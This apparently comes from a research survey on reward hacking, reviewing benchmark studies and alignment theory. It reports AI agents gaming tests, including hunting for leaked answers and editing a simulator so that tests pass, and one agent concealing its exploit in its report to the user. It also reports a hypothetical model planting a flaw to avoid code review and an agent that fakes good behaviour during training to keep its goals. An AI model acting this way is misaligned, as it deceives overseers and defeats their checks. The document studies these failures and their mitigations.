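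In all four pairs, the model exploited its tasks more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a model that had already learned from other models' written reasoning. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All the models had trained on mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks, so they may have learned to exploit similar checks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training runs, so they couldn't tell whether the increases came from this kind of learning or from the reasoning itself.

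Ability played some part even in these settings. In the more complicated ones, such as the one with the missing description, models that had not yet been through the training often made too little progress to have anything to exploit.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured a 56% increase between DeepSeek V3 and R1. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a tool-use test in which V3 exploited the task 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a model related to R1 and also trained by reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time, a 23-fold increase within the same model family.

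Giving a finished model more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models in this experiment exploited their tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models had their highest, or joint highest, exploitation rates with no reasoning. Across all tests, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate and the Claude models had the lowest.

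### A rise and a fall across releases

Luo and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how often successive models passed existing benchmarks without doing the intended work. They used language models to judge 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted an attempt as a violation only if the record showed that the agent had deliberately bypassed the task in a way that affected its grade, or was meant to. Two of the researchers checked 39 attempts by hand and agreed with each other on 31. The language models gave the same verdict as the researchers on all 31.

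The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. The table counts tasks that a model passed, and marks a task as a violation if any passing attempt involved one. For each company, it compares the first two models on tasks that both passed.

| Company | Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Share | Tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 37 |
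| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 13 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 32 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% | 102 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 33 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 96 |

Fable 5 had violations on 25 tasks that Opus 4.7 had passed without one, and GPT-5.6 Sol did on 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without one. The stronger models probably could have passed these tasks without violations too, since the weaker ones did, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the rise.

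The newest models reversed this trend. GPT-6 Astra passed eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it passed 96 without a violation, compared with Sol's 33. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had violations on 12 of those 13. The violation rate covers only passed tasks, so it looks lower when a model gives up a shortcut and then fails. This explains little of the fall, because the rate still dropped from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

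Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment. Most of the violations involved finding a reference solution that the benchmark's designers had unintentionally left accessible. Whether a model could find one depended on how each test was set up, and Luo and colleagues used existing records without standardising the setups. The same problem affects the earlier rise.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the rates were much lower and the pattern was less regular. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 1.3% with GPT-5.5 to 12.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% with GPT-6 Astra. The rate also rose from 1.5% with Fable 5 to 3.0% with Fable 5.1, an increase equivalent to one task in 67.

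### Stronger models with smaller gaps

Two other benchmarks from 2026 found less exploitation in stronger models. *SpecBench* measures how much worse a coding agent's program does on hidden tests than on the tests the agent could see. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. The weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests, and the gap was smaller for stronger models but never zero. The benchmark ranks capability by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test that is a rough guide to programming skill.

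This kind of gap doesn't require any intention to cheat, since a weak programmer can write a program that passes the visible tests but breaks on other inputs. The result does show one way capability can bring the proxy and the true objective closer together. A stronger model may find it easier to write a program that really works, which would pass both sets of tests.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses 21 text-based games with deliberate loopholes, which make exploits easy to detect. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined few exploits with many honest wins. But how often a model exploited one kind of loophole didn't predict how often it exploited another, and results varied even between loopholes of the same kind.

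### Models that look for answers that aren't there

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine models on twenty programming tasks after removing every route by which the answers could leak. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 still looked for the answers on some tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's only suspicious-looking action was a reasonable part of the task. Gui didn't test any OpenAI models.

Models attempted exploits mostly on the hardest tasks, usually after an honest effort had stalled. Gui judged a task's difficulty by how much the reward varied between tries, since a task that a model sometimes solves is close to the limit of its ability. This measure can't distinguish an easy task from one that models always fail, because the reward hardly varies in either case.

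More capable models attempt harder tasks, which could raise their overall cheating rates even if they are no more inclined to cheat on any given task. Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect within single tasks, where the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% when they let models submit again after failing.

Gui argues that the models picked up the habit of looking for answers from training environments that leaked them, and that the habit isn't a sign of intelligence. Differences between related models fit this view but don't prove it. On nine of the tasks, from the software projects FFmpeg and LLVM, the older Kimi K2.7 Code never looked for the answer, while the newer Kimi K3 looked on three. GLM-5.3 also looked on three, and its sibling GLM-5.3 Flash on five.

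### How cheating distorts measures of capability

To find out whether exploitation rises with capability, researchers need a measure of capability that exploitation doesn't affect. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

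| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

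If cheating counts as success, models that cheat more will look more capable, so capability and exploitation will seem correlated even if they are unrelated. Counting cheating as failure creates the opposite bias, because a model may cheat on a task it could have completed honestly and so look less capable than it is.

### Whether the rates follow capability

The rates for language models don't show a consistent trend with capability. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) nevertheless assume in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. They argue that developers lose detail when they reduce complicated human aims to a simple score, and that stronger optimisers are better at finding behaviour the score gets wrong. This fits the highway case and the rise in violations up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the fall that followed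 or the smaller gaps that stronger models had on SpecBench. *EvalSafetyGap* draws no general conclusion about scale from differences between models.

The best evidence that capability increases exploitation comes from the two studies that controlled for the most other factors. Pan and colleagues changed only the size of the network and found harm in five of nine cases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models with their own earlier versions and found more exploitation in all four pairs, but the newer models' training may have taught them to exploit tests as well as making them more capable. None of the studies of language models compared several sizes of the same model after identical training on the same flawed reward, which would be the closest equivalent of Pan and colleagues' experiment.

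Developers also try to remove exploits, which makes newer models hard to compare with older ones. Luo and colleagues describe how the developers of MiMo-V2.6 used a separate agent to search their training environments for leaked answers so they could close the leaks. This may not have been enough, because Gui found that MiMo-V2.6 Flash still looked for answers on several tasks. When developers do remove exploits, a low exploit rate on a familiar benchmark may show only that they knew about its loopholes.

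METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If later models showed much less open cheating, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra's rate of zero on SWE-Bench Pro could therefore reflect better behaviour, a test setup with fewer opportunities to cheat, or exploits that the judges missed. Testing both models in the same setup, with new loopholes that neither had met in training, would help to distinguish between the first two explanations, but it would not show whether the judges had missed exploits.

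## Whether understanding the intended goal removes the problem

People who trust a capable optimiser with an imperfect objective sometimes expect it to take a global view of its task. A global view can mean that the system considers every option the objective ranks, or that it understands what its designers meant.

Searching every option doesn't correct the proxy. In the diverging row of nine, a search of the whole row finds position 7, which has the highest proxy score but the lowest true value. An optimiser that also had the list of true values could predict that the designers would rank position 7 last, but it would still pick position 7 if it chose by proxy score. The extra knowledge helps only if something makes the optimiser act on it.

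### Understanding without adoption

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) says she used to worry that a robot sent to clean a room would clear away a beautiful house of cards, because it couldn't know that anyone valued it. A language model can now tell that the owner probably wants to keep it. Dragan now worries about a model that knows people would disapprove, when "that's not the optimization target we give it".

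Training on a proxy favours high-scoring behaviour whether or not the model understands the intended goal. Suppose a model can do a task honestly for a proxy score of 0.6 or use an exploit for 0.95, and it starts by using the exploit 1% of the time. With the KL penalty from Gans's example and β = 0.05, training raises the exploit's share to about 92%. This result doesn't depend on whether the model knows what its designers want. That knowledge would matter if it changed the scores, for instance if the model reported its exploits to a judge who marked them down.

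Understanding the intended goal can even make a bad objective more dangerous. Dragan imagines a model that learns to get code changes deployed, whether or not people want them. If the model believed that people wanted every change, it would have no reason to hide anything, and people would have many chances to correct it. But if it knew that people would object, it could get more changes deployed by planting a flaw that let it avoid review.

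### Whether models recognise their own exploits

The CoastRunners agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented, so it couldn't have known that it was exploiting the score. METR argues that this explanation no longer applies to language models. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its exploits followed the user's intention, it answered no every time, but on some other tasks it reliably answered yes.

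Later studies looked for the same recognition in what agents wrote while working. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data. In one task, the correct values for all records from the same source, such as a device, included the same offset. An agent could raise its public test score by copying the offset from the training records, but this was useless for new devices.

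In 59% of the 681 runs that two judges agreed were cheating, the agent named the shortcut or questioned its validity. A broader count that includes vague worries about overfitting gives 92%. But an agent can notice a shortcut without disapproving of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its cheating runs and explicitly questioned its validity in 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35%.

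*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that nearly every cheating agent knew what it was doing, but that models varied widely in what they told the user. One agent wondered in its reasoning whether the grader would catch it, but in its report to the user it mentioned only an expected "compatibility value".

Some exploits may still be honest mistakes. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had to improve small language models, and all showed strong awareness of the rules against training on test data. Yet GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly broke the rules on one benchmark, which the paper attributes to the agent often failing to recognise a distinction.

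A model's writing is also imperfect evidence of what it understands. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models mentioned exploitable features more often after reinforcement learning, but couldn't tell whether the models also thought about them more. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a Llama model further trained on synthetic documents judged reward-hacking outputs more favourably than the original model, whether it saw them as its own or another model's. A model may therefore approve of an exploit because it has learned to, even if it can tell what the user wanted.

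Recognition alone does little to stop the behaviour. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Agents cheated in 56.3% of runs with this step and 55.6% without it. METR told o3 that its work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, but o3 still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 attempts. Explicit prohibitions work better in some settings. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, forbidding exploits lowered the exploit rate for all five models tested, though not to zero, and a strict prompt almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating in tests by Zhong and colleagues. Understanding can guide behaviour when instructions tell a model to act on it, but not reliably.

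A model may even need some understanding to find an exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separates a model's judgement of whether its solution is correct from its prediction of what the evaluator will accept. In the paper's coding environment, models visibly hacked only once their answers to direct questions also showed some understanding of the evaluator.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

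Models understand a good deal about what people want, so designers could try to use that understanding as the objective. Dragan thinks asking the model is promising, but her example shows how unstable the answers could be in 2024. A model was asked whether to make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It answered no when it had to explain itself and yes when it didn't.

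In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan, proposed a more formal approach called inverse reward design. The robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true reward, and assumes that the designer tends to write rewards that work well in the setting they had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(λ × true value of the resulting behaviour in that setting).

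Here λ measures how reliably the designer chooses a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a delivery robot in a yard with paths and a lawn. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the robot can go round the lawn in ten steps or cross it in six. The designer can add a heavy penalty for crossing, and does so. The robot initially considers it equally likely that crossing is harmless or does damage worth 20, and assumes λ is 1.

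| | Crossing is harmless | Crossing does damage |
|---|---|---|
| True value with the penalty (robot goes round) | −10 | −10 |
| True value without it (robot crosses) | −6 | −26 |
| Chance that the designer adds the penalty | 1.8% | Almost 100% |

A designer who thought crossing was harmless would rarely add the penalty, so the robot puts the probability that crossing does damage at 98%.

Now the robot moves to a garden with flower beds, which the stated reward doesn't mention. A robot that took the reward literally would cross a bed to save four steps. But the designer wrote the reward for a yard with no flower beds, and would have written the same one whether or not flower beds mattered. The missing penalty therefore isn't evidence that crossing them is harmless. If the robot again starts with even odds that crossing does damage worth 20, crossing has an expected value of −16 and going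 round has a value of −10, so it goes round.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that met lava its designer hadn't planned for. The robot scored each route by the lowest value it received under any of several plausible versions of the true reward, which kept the robot away from the lava. Such a robot can be needlessly cautious, and may also avoid a harmless patch of gravel because it has never seen gravel before.

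### When the model of the designer is wrong

The robot's conclusions depend on its assumptions about the designer. If it assumes a much less careful designer (λ = 0.1), the penalty raises its probability that crossing the lawn does damage, but only to 67%.

A wrong assumption can also make the robot confidently wrong. Suppose it believes that the yard had flower beds and that the designer considered them. A designer who cared about the beds would almost certainly have added a penalty, so the robot takes the missing penalty as strong evidence that they don't matter. With the same distances and damage as for the lawn, it puts the odds that they don't matter at about nine million to one. If the designer never thought about flower beds, the robot destroys them.

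Learning from human feedback has the same weakness. In an example from Dragan, someone asks a model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only a successful booking and approves. A system that assumes the user saw everything will infer that people want it to break into booking systems. More feedback won't correct the error if the system interprets all of it under the same false assumption.

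Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that what people want can't be inferred from behaviour alone, because they make mistakes in pursuing it. The same actions fit a person who pursues a goal perfectly and a person who has the opposite goal but gets every decision wrong. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are about equally simple.

Designers therefore have to supply some assumptions about people. Inverse reward design moves the possible error from the reward to these assumptions. This is an improvement if describing how designers make mistakes is easier than listing everything they care about.

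### Searching for the highest grade is a design choice

The worst cases so far involve a system that searches for whatever scores highest, but developers don't have to build systems this way. In one common proposal, an actor suggests plans, a grader scores them, and the actor aims for the highest score. The actor benefits from any plan the grader scores too highly. Making both components more capable may not help, because a more capable actor can also study how the grader works. The grader would have to score every plan the actor might find correctly, even for a goal as simple as planting trees.

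A system could instead pursue the intended goal and choose among the few plans that occur to it. A doctor who wants patients to recover and one who wants only high ratings from a review panel may both use the panel's advice, and both may sometimes choose a poor treatment. But only the doctor who wants ratings gains from finding out what the panel gets wrong. Considering fewer plans also weakens the optimiser's curse.

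This is a good argument against using a grade as an agent's ultimate goal, but it doesn't give designers a reliable way to instil the intended goal. Training a system on grades is itself a search for behaviour that scores highly, so the resulting system may have habits that fooled the grader even if it never reasons about grades.

### Doubts about strong goal-directedness

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) questions whether capable systems will maximise anything consistently. Always choosing the action that maximises a fixed objective takes too much computation for any physical system. Grace therefore calls real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents" and places them on a spectrum. Her examples range from a simple thermostat, near one end, to a system that would renovate your house, fund research and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees, near the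 other.

A system could be useful without being a strong maximiser. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidier. If strong maximisers tend to cause damage when their objectives are slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to prefer weaker ones. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

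Buyers also have reason to want more goal-directedness, because it saves them from planning the work themselves. As Grace acknowledges, they may accept more of it than is good for society, since other people bear some of the harm.

Grace also doubts that learned values would lack whole components. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many faces rarely do. This is a fair reason not to treat every proxy like the one that omitted beauty. But ordinary samples from a generator don't show what a search for the highest-scoring image would find. Similarly, best-of-n can look safe at small n because a few samples don't show what a stronger search would find.

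### Whether training reaches the same optimum by any path

An opposing argument is that weak or harmless goals won't survive further training. If a network could contain a more effective agent, training may eventually find it, even if its weights are far from the current ones. The new agent may keep parts of the old one but store its goals elsewhere in the network.

Training on reward may also fail to select the new agent's goals. An agent that understands it is in training, and wants to avoid changes to its goals, will earn as much reward as it can whatever they are. Two such agents with different goals then get equal scores, much as the two image classifiers had equal training accuracy but performed differently on new images. On this view, understanding makes the problem worse, because it lets an agent with the wrong goals behave perfectly during training.

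Some evidence for the claim about distant optima comes from "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the general solution formed gradually in the network, starting well before accuracy on new examples improved. So training can move towards a distant solution while a nearer one still produces the answers.

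But these were small networks learning arithmetic, with a penalty on large weights. Other results show that the path training takes can strongly affect which solution it reaches. The classifier first trained on random labels stopped at a poor solution close to its starting point, and reinforcement learning can get stuck when an agent never tries the better behaviour. Training sometimes reaches distant optima, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally will.

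### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that maximised the wrong objective would tend to make consistent mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of current models' error is consistent in this sense. They ran each model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. The table shows the calculation for a question whose correct answer is A, using a squared-error version of the measure.

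| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in the longer half of a model's attempts at the same question, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

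Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser taking steps towards the lowest point of a simple function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems will probably fail inconsistently on complex tasks, more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

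This conclusion has little bearing on misspecified objectives, because Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks' objectives had no meaningful errors. When the training objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve and the models' other errors shrink. They therefore see their results as a reason to do more research on reward hacking.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's incoherence measure is a share and doesn't reflect how large the errors are, so a superhuman system that almost never failed could still score as highly incoherent. He also points out that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of five groups of questions.

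In the last row of the table, the model makes only one kind of mistake, yet its error-incoherence is 90%. By the same calculation, a coding agent that cheated in one run in ten, always with the same trick, would count as highly incoherent.

A reply on the paper's behalf accepted some of the criticism, including that parts of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. It suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

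*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about longer reasoning. A long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the extra variation in answers could come from the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

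### Disputes that experiments could settle

To test whether a model recognises exploits, researchers could ask it before a task which solutions the user would reject, then check whether it uses one. Asking beforehand would rule out the possibility that the model judges a solution unacceptable only when questioned afterwards.

Researchers could test whether understanding protects against a bad proxy by training copies of one model on the same flawed reward and teaching only some of them what the designers want. If understanding is enough, the informed copies should exploit the flaw less, and the difference should last as training continues.

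The claim that training reaches the same optimum by any path is also testable, at least in small models. Researchers could give copies of a model different goals, train them all on the same reward, and then put them in situations where those goals call for different actions. If the path doesn't matter, the original goals shouldn't predict what the copies do. Grace's claim about buyers is also partly factual, and sales of more and less independent agents could help to test it.

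Such results would be weaker evidence about systems far more capable than the ones tested, particularly if the more capable systems could recognise a test. For inverse reward design, experiments in a yard without flower beds cannot show how much the designer would mind losing flower beds.

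## Ways to limit or redirect strong optimisation

Designers who can't get a proxy exactly right can limit how hard a system optimises it, or correct the proxy while the system runs. Neither would be necessary if they could put enough information into the proxy at the start to make full optimisation safe.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy calculate a minimum for that information. In their model, the agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Its designers must fix the proxy before they or the agent learn which outcomes are achievable.

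They compare the result with two baselines. The upper one is the best an agent can do with no information about its environment or its designers' wishes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The lower one is what happens when a capable agent fully optimises a reward unrelated to those wishes. For example, a superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to get the highest-scoring images. A result counts as catastrophic if its true value is below a safety threshold set between the two baselines.

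In a more realistic example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen when sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This increases its reward but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could change the reward to rule out these two tricks, but they would have to foresee all the others to rule them out too.

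The minimum is easiest to derive in a simple case. Suppose a random 1% of outcomes are safe, with a true value of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a true value of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and the agent can bring about only those in one group. Once it learns which group that is, it picks the outcome there with the highest proxy reward. For the true value to average 0.5, the top-ranked outcome has to be safe in half of the groups. Which outcomes are safe in one group is independent of which are safe in the others, so the designers have to supply information about every group.

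The minimum for each group is the KL divergence between a 50% and a 1% chance of safety:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits.

The total is this figure divided by the attainability, which is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. Here the attainability is one in a million.

| Attainability | Minimum information in the proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 bits |
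| One in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits, or 0.3 terabytes |

Judging which of two outcomes is better provides at most one bit of information, so the third row requires at least 2.3 million judgements.

### What the minimum depends on

These amounts are not obviously impractical. The text of a short novel takes up about 0.3 megabytes, and 0.3 terabytes fits on a laptop. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger amounts for the coding agent, whose outcomes are complete records of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one safe record might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of such records in case some are unattainable.

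The estimate of terabytes per record holds only if safe records are extraordinarily rare, because the KL factor grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a billion raises the factor from 2.3 bits to only 14. Safe records could be rare enough for the estimate if every conceivable record is counted, since nearly all of them are noise. But the theorem also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it is attainable, which is doubtful if most of the noise could never occur.

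The theorem's minimum depends on how attainable the most attainable outcome is, so one safe outcome that was always available would reduce it to a few bits. Doing nothing is not such an outcome, because an idle agent could still end up with any of a vast number of records, depending on what else happened, and each one is very unlikely. The theorem also treats the rewards of different records as independent, so learning that one idle record is safe gives no information about the others.

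Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a limitation. In a second theorem, they group outcomes with the same reward into cells and use the attainability of a whole cell. They argue that this would make little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million. The minimum is still 2.3 million bits if they are all attainable in the same environments, but it drops to 3.7 bits if they are attainable independently, because at least one is then attainable 63% of the time.

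Idleness could be even easier to specify, since an agent can usually stay idle whatever else happens. A proxy that ranks idleness first would be safe but useless. The theorem covers only safety thresholds up to the upper baseline, so it doesn't establish how much information a proxy needs to be useful as well as safe.

The minimum also applies only if the designers fix the proxy in advance. In the simple case, an agent that could report which group was attainable would need information about only that group, and about 7 bits could be enough to identify a safe outcome. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning what their designers want, for instance by asking when they are unsure about an outcome.

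### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help even when the proxy contains very little information. They start from P₀, which chooses at random among the best policies available without any information, and find the distribution over policies P that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(P‖P₀).

A larger λ means stronger optimisation. This is the KL penalty from Gans's example, with λ equal to 1/β.

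The theorem, called Goldilocks' law, states that for any amount of information, however small, optimising some proxy that contains no more than that amount does better at some value of λ than not optimising. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. If the information is below the minimum for safety, full optimisation is catastrophic, so this intermediate strength does better than either full optimisation or none.

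When λ is very small, the change in true value is roughly λ times the covariance between the proxy and true rewards across the starting policies, so any proxy with a positive covariance raises true value at first. In Gans's language model, expected acceptability rises at first as λ grows and later falls below its starting level.

Under the law, a suitable proxy and strength exist, but the designers' own proxy may not be suitable. Even if it is, they can't use the law to work out which strength to use or whether the gain would be large enough to notice.

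### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits optimisation by choosing at random among high-scoring actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer supplies a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. The quantiliser ranks the actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

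A quantiliser with parameter q never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as it occurs in the trusted distribution. If harm can't be negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose human traders make a decision that crashes the market once in 100,000 decisions, and a crash does a million units of harm. Their expected harm is 10 units per decision. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 crashes the market at most once in 1,000 decisions, so its expected harm is at most 1,000 units per decision. A maximiser would crash the market every time if doing so had the highest proxy score.

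The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten.

The next table shows quantilisers applied to Gans's language model, in which the rare output C has the highest proxy score and the lowest true acceptability.

| q | Chance of selecting C | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|
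| 1 (no selection) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.800 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.400 |

With q = 0.5, the quantiliser does better than both best-of-n at its peak (0.844) and the KL penalty at its best setting (about 0.86). But with q below about 0.06, it does worse than no selection.

The satisficer, an older idea, accepts any action that scores above a set threshold. One objection is that building a maximiser could be a very effective way to pass the threshold. A quantiliser is unlikely to build one if the people it learned from almost never would.

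### Where the guarantee fails

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an action's true value into the proxy score and an unstated part. A quantiliser gives the best guarantee if the unstated part has an upper limit. Without that limit, it could keep the trusted distribution's bad actions and drop the good ones that made up for them. Suppose the unstated part is +100 for half of the trusted distribution's actions and −100 for the other half, so it averages zero. If the harmful half has the higher proxy scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions. If the unstated part has no upper or lower limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

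Repeated decisions are another weakness, because the factor of 1/q applies to each one. If a harmful plan takes ten steps, and people take the required action 10% of the time at each step, they would complete the plan by chance once in 10 billion attempts. If the harmful action has the highest score at every step, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 always takes it and so completes the plan. Choosing a complete ten-step plan in a single decision would keep the probability to at most one in a billion, but the system then couldn't adapt along the way.

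The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such distributions would come from. A model trained to imitate people may take harmful actions that people wouldn't, and selecting on the proxy can make those actions up to 1/q times as common.

Carey tested quantilisers that learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but earned proxy reward for being far to the right, so the full optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill. The second rewarded leaning forward as a proxy for moving forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers and could then score indefinitely.

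The quantilisers achieved higher true rewards than the full optimiser in all three tasks. The strictest one, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation on the leaning task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of these was pinball, even though it was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games, which is very little to learn from.

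### KL penalties compared with quantilisers

A KL penalty limits the average log ratio between new and old probabilities, while a quantiliser limits the largest ratio. The difference matters most for rare outputs. As in the heavy-tailed examples, a policy can make a one-in-a-billion output appear once in 100 samples with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantiliser with the same divergence has q = 0.86, so it could raise the output's probability to at most 1.16 in a billion.

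*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* connects the two methods through a family of divergences with a parameter α. Setting α to 1 gives the KL divergence, and penalising the divergence with infinite α gives an approximate quantiliser. The paper also describes a drawback of quantilisers. Suppose an AI can solve a Sudoku puzzle, but not the way a person would, so its attempts to imitate people usually fail. If they succeed once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 solves the puzzle at most once in 10,000 attempts.

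Under a KL penalty, always solving the puzzle adds about 13.8 nats of divergence, so the agent will do it if a solution is worth more than 13.8β. The KL penalty therefore allows rare outputs with very high scores, whether they are excellent or terrible, while the quantiliser blocks both. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests setting the KL budget according to the amount of preference data.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

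Designers can also keep the search unchanged and make the proxy more conservative. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) shows that a low average error in the reward model isn't enough to make best-of-n safe. In the paper's worst case, best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least about 0.17 × ε√n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs.

The shortfall grows because a rare output adds little to the average error, however wrong the reward model is about it. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the model is exactly right about every output except one, which has a probability of 1%. The error on that output can be as large as 1, since 1% of 1² is 0.1². With best-of-300, that output is among the samples 95% of the time. A quantiliser's average error is at most ε/√q, however many samples it draws.

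An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, which may make different mistakes. In this invented example, three models score three answers.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Exploits an error in one model | 1.8, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
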